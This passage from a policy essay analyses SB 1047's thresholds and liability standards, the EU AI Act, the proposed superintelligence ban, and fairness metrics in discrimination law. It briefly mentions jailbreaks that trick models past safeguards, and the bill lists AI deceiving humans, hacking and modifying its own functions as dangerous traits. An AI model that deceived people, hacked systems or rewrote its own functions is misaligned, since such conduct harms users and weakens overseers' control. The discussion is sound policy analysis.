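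The cluster definition had a separate gap. Operators of large clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A cluster one-tenth that size fell outside the definition but could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 290 days at 40 percent efficiency. The developer would still have had duties, but the cluster's operator would not have had to identify the developer.

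### Models built on other models

The spring versions put the main duties on whoever trained an original covered model and treated anything built from it as a derivative. This made sense for a hobbyist making small changes to a downloaded model, but the definition put no upper limit on the changes, a flaw Mowshowitz described that May. A company could have taken an existing open model, trained it with a hundred times as much compute as its makers had used, and called the result a derivative. It would then have had no duties, despite having done nearly all the work. The original developer had to consider what others might do with its model, because the March version counted hazardous capabilities that appeared only after third-party experts had modified the model.

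In June the drafters added a threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. With less compute, the result was still a derivative. In the Assembly committee's summary of the definitions, however, a new covered model needed compute "equal to or greater than" 3 × 10^25, and a derivative was a copy fine-tuned with compute "not exceeding" the same number, so a run of exactly 3 × 10^25 operations satisfied both definitions. That case would never have reached a court, but programmers catch this kind of error by habit, and it can do real damage when the number is round and common, such as an age or a head count.

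Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the next changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Users of open models may not know how much fine-tuning a model had before they downloaded it, so one amendment counted only a person's own fine-tuning toward the threshold.

That solution made it possible to split a run. Three companies could each spend 10^25 operations on the same covered model, one after another, without any of them reaching the threshold. Calvin wrote that common-law standards would stop people from coordinating runs to evade the law. This prediction about courts is reasonable if the companies had agreed on a plan, but weaker if each company improved on the previous one's published model, as open-source developers normally do.

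The other change was the $10 million minimum. Under the worked example's assumptions, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so the minimum would exclude no one unless the price fell below 48 cents an hour. It therefore had almost no effect when legislators added it. It did limit what an agency could do later, since officials could lower the compute threshold for fine-tuning but not the dollar amount.

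The European Commission chose a ratio instead. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the two approaches set nearly the same threshold. For one trained with 10^27, California's fixed line would apply to a modification using 3 percent of the original compute, while the EU's ratio would still require more than a third. The fixed line is easier to apply when nobody has published the original model's compute, but the ratio better identifies companies that did a large share of the work.

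### The EU's rebuttable threshold

A model that crossed SB 1047's thresholds was covered, whereas the EU AI Act's threshold only creates a presumption, which assigns the burden of proof. The Act's test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will.

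The provider can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception whose particular characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risk. For instance, a company might have used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turned out far weaker than its rivals. The Commission decides, but the provider has the burden of persuasion, so the model stays in the regulated class if the Commission is left in doubt.

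A model below the 10^25 compute threshold can still be in the class, because the Commission can designate it on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt the Commission to do so. The EU can therefore correct the threshold's errors both when it includes a model it shouldn't and when it misses one it should include, but providers are less certain whether their models are covered.

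The March version of SB 1047 also had an exemption, which spared a developer most of the safeguards if it could rule out hazardous capabilities. The developer made that judgment itself and certified it under penalty of perjury, whereas in the EU a provider has to convince the regulator. The Assembly committee's June amendments removed what remained of this provision, by then called the limited duty exemption. After that, a developer of a harmless model above the thresholds would have had to go through the same process as everyone else, though presumably more easily.

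Falling computing prices also affect the two laws differently. On the worked example's assumptions, a 10^25 run costs $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $7 million at $1. The EU law has no cost test, so its threshold stays the same while more companies can afford to cross it. Unless the EU raises it, the class of "most advanced" models will eventually include many ordinary ones.

### Who may move the line

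Legislatures amend statutes slowly, so most drafters let someone else update the numbers that determine which models a law covers. They then have to decide how much control over the law's scope to delegate. The bill tracker Congress Docket describes a cautious version of this delegation in S. 2938, a 2025 federal bill.

| Measure | Number that can change | Who may change it | What they may not change |
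|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June | Both compute thresholds, from 2027 | Frontier Model Division | The $100 million test |
| SB 1047, August | Both compute thresholds, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board | The $100 million and $10 million tests |
| EU AI Act | The 10^25 presumption | European Commission by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The underlying test of high-impact capabilities |
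| S. 2938 | The 10^26 definition | Secretary of Energy by rule, if Congress approves | Anything Congress does not approve |

California's fixed dollar amounts limited its agency more than the list of powers suggests. Suppose the agency had lowered the main threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 to cover smaller models. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so no model trained with less than that would have been covered, however low the threshold. At $1, the same money buys twice as many operations, which is already more than 10^26, so lowering the threshold would have had no effect. The agency could always have narrowed the law by raising the threshold, but it would have lost the power to widen the law as prices fell.

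The June text was much looser about fine-tuning. The Division had criteria to follow, but no dollar minimum stopped it from setting the threshold low enough to include small companies. Andreessen Horowitz's worry about an expanding law was justified on this point, and the $10 million minimum addressed it.

S. 2938 sends every change back to Congress. That protects companies from an ambitious agency but gives up most of the speed that makes delegation useful. The EU's arrangement seems the better compromise for a number that will certainly go out of date, since the legislators can block a change but don't have to find time to vote for it.

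### The superintelligence bill's "precursor" traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses compute to define only part of its scope. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would pause work on "advanced AI" until a new federal department has set rules. The bill's official summary defines "advanced AI" as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The permanent ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do.

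Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the ban, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, came out before the bill's text. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers call an AI that merely matches people artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the summary's definition already covered a product on sale. According to Stan, the introduced bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, which is a higher bar, and systems that could plan and carry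 out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The larger dispute is about a third category, which the libertarian magazine Reason examined in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

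Reason argues that the ban would apply to the leading companies' current models. It cites the sponsors' own September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

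The press release is not part of the bill, and a court would start with the bill's words. "Automate the process" could mean doing all of AI research without people, a much stronger condition than doing some of it. The bill's structure somewhat supports a narrow reading, because courts try to interpret laws so that every provision has an effect. If all leading models were already illegal because of their traits, a temporary pause on advanced AI would apply to much less. The sponsors' one-page summary also mentions supervising the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expected some models with such capabilities to remain in a safer form.

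Those arguments are weaker for deception. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel arguably has the capacity to deceive humans, and the list of traits sets no minimum degree that would exclude it. Reason's conclusion is a fair reading of an ambiguous text, and for this trait it is probably the more natural one. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters at the launch that the bill would not pause all AI systems. His statement is compatible with Reason's argument, which is about the most capable models and a ban separate from the pause.

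Unclear boundaries are especially harmful in a criminal law. Reason notes that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and Cappelletti (2026) reports a maximum of 20 years in prison in some cases in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. An engineer who knows that a model speeds up some research would need to know how much speedup the law allows.

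Some technical staff backed the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. In the quotes, they discuss the danger of superintelligence, on which they have relevant knowledge, but not the bill's definitions. People in their position could also tell a drafter which of the six traits their employers' models already have.

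Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term once and never defines it. In the list of precursor traits, the first comes closest to a definition. To make it usable, a drafter would have to specify how much of the research a system must do without people, or how much faster the research must go than some stated baseline.

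## Turning a legal test into a metric

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have reduced disparate impact, a doctrine of US discrimination law that courts apply in several steps, to one ratio with a cut-off of 0.8. The ratio was easy to program, and it spread through popular software, often under the doctrine's name.

### The steps of a disparate-impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black candidates at a higher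 rate than white candidates, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

Suppose an employer's résumé-scoring program marks people down for gaps in their work history and passes fewer women than men. A woman who sues has to choose a comparison population, such as everyone who applied or only the qualified applicants, and the choice can decide the case. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a salmon cannery's production-line workers were mostly nonwhite and its other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court refused to infer disparate impact from this, because the production-line workers were not the pool of qualified applicants for the other jobs.

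The woman then needs statistical evidence that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and evidence that the program caused it. If the program passed men and women at the same rate and interviewers then rejected more women, a claim about the program would fail.

The employer can answer, in the statute's words, that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It must then show that gaps in a work history are related to how well people do this job. Even then, the woman can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that works equally well, such as a version of the program that ignores the gaps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is otherwise hostile to the doctrine, sets out the same sequence of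 burdens.

### From a guideline to a definition

The 0.8 figure comes from guidelines on hiring tests that four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The guidelines add that a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

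In 2015 the computer scientists Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues turned this into a formal definition. Let X = 1 stand for the majority group, X = 0 for the minority and C = YES for the favourable decision. A dataset then has disparate impact if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, call this "epistemic trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for passing judgment in a field where one lacks competence. They trace the changes that turned the guideline into the definition.

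| In the guideline | In the definition | What the change drops |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio is disparate impact | Every other step of the case |
| Employment decisions | Any decision with a good and a bad outcome | The guideline's limited field |
| Any race, sex or ethnic group | Two groups | Differences among smaller groups |
| Comparison with the group that has the highest rate | Comparison with the majority | Cases in which a minority does best |
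| People affected by the employer's practice | The rows of a dataset | The argument over the comparison population |

The first change is the most serious because it turns a reason to investigate into a verdict. Changing the groups can also reverse the result. For example, an employer might hire 30 percent of applicants from the majority, 50 percent from minority group A and 27 percent from minority group B. Group B's rate is 0.54 of the highest rate, which is below four-fifths, but 0.90 of the majority's, which is above it. If a programmer merges A and B into one minority group, and each has the same number of applicants, the merged rate is 1.28 times the majority's and the metric no longer shows group B's low rate.

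The ratio also depends on which outcome the programmer counts. A lender that approves 98 percent of men and 96 percent of women has an approval ratio of 0.98, but it turns down women at twice the rate of men.

Watkins and colleagues correct the comparison between groups by dividing each group's rate by the highest rate and reporting the lowest result. The corrected formula is closer to the guideline but still covers only the opening step of a case, and they ask researchers to stop calling the formula "disparate impact".

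### Where the ratio and the significance test disagree

Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, according to Watkins and colleagues. A common test divides the gap between two hiring rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hiring rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall hiring rate. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if z is above 1.96. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court spoke of "two or three standard deviations", which corresponds to a z of 2 or 3.

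| Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | No | Yes |
| 500,000 of 1,000,000 | 498,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.996 | 2.8 | No | Yes |

The small employer hired 17 of its 40 applicants. If it had chosen those 17 at random, a gap at least this large would have occurred about half the time. At the same hiring rates, the gap would be statistically significant only with about 84 applicants of each sex. If the employer had hired one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. That ratio satisfies the guideline, which uses "less than" four-fifths, but it still counts as disparate impact under the 2015 definition, which uses "less than or equal to".

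Chance is not a credible explanation for the gap in hiring rates at the employer with 20,000 applicants. The employer hired 500 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate, and software that checked only the ratio would have reported no problem.

The example with two million applicants shows why statistical significance alone is a weak test. With enough data, almost any gap is statistically significant, even one of a fifth of a percentage point. This matters for AI hiring tools because one vendor may score applicants for many employers. The guidelines' requirement of practical as well as statistical significance therefore makes sense.

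The Supreme Court has referred to the four-fifths rule, so Watkins and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that only regulators use it, and only out of court. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, the Court noted that minority candidates' pass rates were about half those of white candidates, well below the EEOC's 80 percent standard. But the Court treated this as a threshold showing, far short of a strong reason to think that the city would have lost a disparate-impact case. The decision therefore supports the main point that Watkins and colleagues make.

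### The ratio in fairness software

Watkins and colleagues examined seven toolkits for measuring bias in AI systems, as they stood in February 2022. Six suggested an 80 percent threshold. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, called a ratio above 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". This misreads the guidelines, which only describe what the agencies will generally regard as evidence.

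Aequitas, another toolkit, defined a "pass" in an audit as a ratio between groups from 0.8 to 1.25, and applied the same range to other measures, including false positive rates. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent range in a tutorial on medical spending. Two commercial products, from Salesforce and Fairplay, used the threshold in finance, where different discrimination laws apply.

The paper reports more than 600,000 total downloads, but this overstates how far the error had spread, because more than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold and did not call its ratio "disparate impact". Watkins and colleagues praise Fairlearn for this. They also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80 percent threshold from IBM's toolkit. Their survey shows that the software encouraged false legal claims, but not how many users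 made such claims or whether any lost a lawsuit by relying on a passing score.

### Other mismatches with case law

The ratio is one of several terms that changed meaning when researchers borrowed them. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) compare the vocabulary of machine learning papers with US cases. The papers often equate disparate treatment with using a protected attribute, such as race, as an input. In law, disparate treatment depends mainly on whether the decision-maker had a discriminatory motive. Xiang and Raji add that an algorithm cannot have intentions, so the concept may not apply to the software at all. That would not protect an employer who deliberately chose software that rejects women, since the motive would be the employer's.

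Many papers also describe protected groups as minorities, but the law protects everyone from discrimination by race or sex, and white men brought several of the landmark cases. A definition that covers only harm to minorities is therefore narrower than the law.

Black women have lost discrimination cases in court because they could not show discrimination against Black people in general or women in general, and researchers' software can miss the same discrimination if it checks one attribute at a time. Suppose four equally large groups apply for a job, and the employer hires 60 percent of Black men and white women but 40 percent of Black women and white men. Black and white applicants are hired at the same overall rate, and so are men and women, but Black women are hired at only two-thirds the rate of Black men.

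Correcting a biased model raises another legal problem. Several toolkits include a "disparate impact remover", which alters data until the ratio passes. In *Ricci*, New Haven had discarded its exam results because too few minority firefighters would have won promotion, and the Court held that this was disparate treatment. Xiang and Raji report that some researchers took this to mean the law might forbid correcting an algorithm's output. Other scholars read the case narrowly, because the decision rested partly on the time and money the firefighters had spent preparing for the exam. Both views are predictions about how courts will rule. Their paper's account of affirmative action is out of date, because it relies on decisions that let universities consider race as one factor in admissions, a practice the Supreme Court rejected in 2023.

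Xiang and Raji also make a slip when they write that liability can follow if the plaintiff "cannot establish" a less discriminatory alternative. The law requires the plaintiff to establish one. Most lawyers would correct the error without noticing, but a programmer who copied the sentence into code would reverse the last step of the test.

Lawyers make the opposite kind of mistake. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if the algorithms did not use protected attributes or close proxies. Xiang and Raji point out that leaving out those variables does not show that an algorithm has no causal effect on the disparity.

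### Screening tools and legally grounded measures

A simple ratio is useful for deciding where to look. Regulators with small budgets use the four-fifths rule this way, and a company can run the same check on every version of a model before a lawyer sees any of them. A screen can leave out parts of the legal test, but it should rarely miss a serious problem. The ratio alone can miss one, as the example of the employer with 20,000 applicants shows. Software that reported the ratio, z and the number of people affected would catch that case with little extra work. It should label the result as a reason to investigate, because a passing score cannot establish that a practice is lawful.

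*Legally grounded fairness objectives* (Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison, 2020) tries to bring more of the law into the metric itself. Common definitions of fairness contradict one another, so someone has to decide how much each should count. The paper proposes using the damages a court would be expected to award. For each definition, it multiplies the probability that a court would prefer that definition by the total cost of the decisions that would have come out differently under it, then adds the results.

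Suppose a court has a 70 percent chance of preferring a definition that would change 10 decisions, and a 30 percent chance of preferring one that would change 40. If each wrong decision costs $5,000, the expected damages are 0.7 × 10 × $5,000 + 0.3 × 40 × $5,000, or $95,000. A developer would then adjust the model to minimize this total.

Holden-Sim and colleagues tried the method on data from COMPAS, a system that some US courts use to predict reoffending. The gap between racial groups in the share labelled high-risk fell from 0.236 to 0.029, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 0.162 to 0.033. Accuracy dropped from 67.0 to 65.7 percent, and the reliability of a high-risk label differed more between the groups. The legal part of the method remained hypothetical, since the algorithm gives each definition equal weight and the illustrative scenarios use costs of 0 and 1 in place of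 real damages. They acknowledge that real use would need legal advice, because courts seldom use formal fairness measures. The method set different cut-offs for the two racial groups, which a court might well treat as disparate treatment.

Damages are a poor guide to harm in this area of law for another reason. *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024) notes that in 1991 Congress allowed compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. A measure based on expected damages would therefore value the same lost job differently depending on the employer's motive.

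Giannopoulos and colleagues offer criteria for choosing a fairness definition for each use, instead of one formula for all of them. This suits discrimination law better, because the legal test varies by sector and country. In EU law, the nearest equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. The test for it is whether a practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means, which a cut-off borrowed from American hiring guidelines cannot determine.

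### Federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact, the doctrine that the software is said to measure. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's alert, quotes Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then decided to stop disparate-impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases".

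On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional because it pressured employers to make decisions based on race. The office said disparate impact should be used only to expose practices that are probably intentional discrimination. Under its reading, employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

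These changes all concern steps that the ratio leaves out. A toolkit would have given an employer the same score on 8 June and 10 June, although the government's view of the employer's legal position had changed completely.

Crowell & Moring point out that the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The opinion's weakest point is its presumption that hiring practices are job-related, because Title VII requires employers to demonstrate that they are. But Title VII does not define "business necessity", and the office could cite a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court gave defendants some leeway. Any claim about whether judges will accept the argument is a prediction.

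Agencies have acted without waiting for the courts. In July the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The EEOC moved to end the yearly reports in which large employers list their workers' demographics (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). That would leave outsiders with less data for finding disparities.

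The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may also be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had submitted a proposal to rescind them for White House review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027, though other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Rescission would not change Title VII. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question under the statute is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. To answer it, an employer needs evidence about the job, which a comparison of hiring rates can't provide.

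## Choosing a liability rule and a standard of care

Programmers turned the four-fifths rule from a guideline into a formula. Negligence also has a formula, but it came from a judge, and courts still rarely calculate with it. The final version of SB 1047 took its standard of reasonable care from negligence law, so researchers who argued about what the bill required were partly arguing about a much older body of law.

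A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by doing so caused damage. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can plan cyberattacks. An attacker uses it to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The death is the damage. Duty is usually easy to prove in California because, according to a 2025 bill analysis from the California Legislature, section 1714 of the Civil Code "imposes a duty of care on all persons".

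To prove breach, the family would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test. Causation would probably be harder to prove. The family would need to show that the test would have revealed the danger, and that a reasonable developer would then have done something that saved the patient.

The developer would also blame the attacker. Someone else's deliberate crime can relieve a careless defendant of liability, but usually not if the defendant should have foreseen that kind of crime and guarded against it. Events change what a developer can foresee. In August 2024, the technology trade association NetChoice dismissed the harms in the bill as "entirely theoretical" in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws cited reports of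 AI agents "hacking companies in the real world". A developer who claims today that nobody could have expected such an attack has a much weaker defence than in 2024.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). By his formula, a defendant is careless to leave out a precaution if

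B < P × L

Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice P stands for the reduction in probability. If a $4 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point, it averts an expected loss of 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, and omitting it is negligent. If it cuts the chance by half a point, it averts only $2.5 million, and omitting it is not negligent. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.8 percentage points.

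Each safeguard has to avert more in losses than it adds in cost. Suppose a second safeguard also costs $4 million and averts a further $3.5 million. The formula doesn't require it, even though the pair averts $8.5 million for $8 million, because buying only the first gives a net gain of $1 million instead of $500,000.

Courts rarely calculate like this because nobody has the numbers. Hand wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that, of the three quantities, only the burden could ever be estimated, and often not even that. In the example, the answer depends on whether the safeguard reduces the risk by one point or by half a point, and no test could measure that difference for a catastrophe that has never happened.

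Academic researchers in California made a similar point against SB 1047. They objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting", according to the state's Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024). This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know P, but it is weaker against a negligence standard, because juries don't need a value for P to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. They can draw on expert witnesses, earlier warnings and the practice of other companies.

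Matching other companies' precautions is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none. A jury might also punish a developer for weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the jury heard that Ford had left out cheap improvements to the Pinto's fuel system to save money. A California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which were awarded on top of compensation.

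Under strict liability, the developer in the example would pay for the harm with or without the safeguard. SB 1047 did not impose strict liability. Senator Wiener said in May 2024 that he had personally rejected automatic liability for damage. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "it is not strict liability".

### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

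Until August, SB 1047 used the phrase "reasonable assurance" instead. Every developer of a covered model needed a safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the model's risks. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

Many opponents wrongly described reasonable assurance as a guarantee. Brookings cites a letter from Caltech researchers who called the necessary level of confidence "virtually impossible". At the time, the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The researchers were right that nobody can rule out every dangerous use of a large model, but the bill did not ask developers to do so.

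Other opponents made the same mistake. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The exemption was optional, and it depended on what a developer could "reasonably exclude". *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to readers of a machine learning newsletter, called it "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure" that nobody used a model to cause great harm. CalChamber wrote that developers would be liable for failing to block "any and all conceivable uses", even after a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The bill gives no support to the claim about all conceivable uses, but it gives some to the point about jailbreaks, because it expected developers to consider what happened when someone removed a model's safeguards.

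Supporters of the bill also wrote as if it required certainty. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that a model's original developer was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of versions that other people fine-tuned below the compute threshold, and doubted that this was possible. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, yet OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour. That is 65 million times less data, but the bill treated a fine-tuned model as new only once the fine-tuning used almost a third of the original compute. The difficulty was real, although "guaranteeing" overstated the developer's duty.

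Reasonable care depends on whether the developer did what a sensible developer would have done, while reasonable assurance depends on how confident the evidence allowed it to be in the result. Accountants use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence in a company's accounts. Suppose a developer runs every known test on a model, but the tests are too crude to show much. It has probably taken reasonable care in its testing, but it may still lack reasonable assurance. Under the old wording, which required assurance, the developer would have been under pressure to hold the model back until better tests existed. Under the new wording, which requires care, it could release the model if a reasonable developer would have done so.

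Brookings concludes that the change probably made safety requirements less rigorous but the law more certain, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. The gain in certainty is easy to exaggerate, because cases about barges and fuel tanks don't establish how many weeks of testing are enough for a developer. The August amendments gave courts more factors to consider: the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive.

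The new phrase did not satisfy the critics who had objected to guarantees. After the change, NetChoice still quoted eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do", although reasonable care has never required that much control over other people.

Critics had better support in another sentence of the bill. The California Legislature's final text prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, without mentioning care or the developer's knowledge. A developer that tested carefully and still missed a serious danger might therefore have broken this rule while meeting its other duties. A court could have avoided that result by counting a risk as unreasonable only if a careful developer would have recognised it, but the bill did not specify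 this.

### What "materially enabled" means

In his LessWrong post *My takes on SB-1047* (leogao, 2024), Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, says he read the whole bill before signing a letter supporting it. He also asked a law professor about the terms "reasonable care" and "materially contribute". One of the bill's sponsors had recommended the professor, who had not worked directly on drafting or lobbying. Gao said he would have preferred a completely independent lawyer but could not afford one in the time available.

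Gao's post appeared on 9 September 2024, the same day that Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a statement of support signed by people including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the head of legal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The signatories argued that it was "feasible and appropriate" to test powerful models for severe harms, a claim that researchers can judge without knowing tort law. Gao went further and predicted how courts would apply the bill.

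His account of reasonable care is sound. He describes it as the cost-benefit analysis a reasonable person would have done, and points out that it doesn't require people to drive at 2 miles an hour. In his main example, a developer tests an open model thoroughly, and years later someone discovers a new way to combine it with other software and makes a bioweapon. He concludes that the developer would not be liable, because it could not have anticipated the discovery. That forecast is reasonable, but the bill required protocols to cover modifications such as giving a model tools or combining it with other software, so the developer would have had to consider the methods that people could already expect.

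The post is less reliable on causation. It treats "materially contributing" as the bill's test and reads the phrase to mean that the critical harm would not have happened without the model. Lawyers call this a but-for test. Gao estimates that a model that halved a terrorist's costs would probably not meet this test, while one that cut them a hundredfold probably would.

But the definition of critical harm used a different phrase, "caused or materially enabled", and "materially contribute" appeared only in an exclusion for models combined with other software. A lawyer who is asked about one phrase may answer correctly and never learn that the main clause uses another.

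"Materially contribute" is not normally a but-for test. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had breathed in silica dust, only some of it because of his employer's breach of duty. Britain's House of Lords held the employer liable because that part of the dust had made more than a negligible contribution to his disease. The steelworker did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without it.

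California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test the state's Supreme Court endorsed in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the court explained that this test usually gives the same answer as a but-for test, but also covers cases where each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two people carelessly start fires, and either fire alone would have destroyed a house, neither person is responsible under a but-for test, but both can be held responsible under the substantial-factor test.

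The bill's wording also counts against Gao's reading. If "materially enabled" meant that the harm could not have happened without the model, it would have added almost nothing to "caused". The phrase more naturally means significant help, which might include help that a determined attacker could have done without, though with more difficulty. Calvin wrote in his overview of the August amendments that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily and the developer's model "didn't help". The bill was ambiguous about cases between no help and indispensable help. Gao chose the reading that favoured developers most, and a court might well have chosen another.

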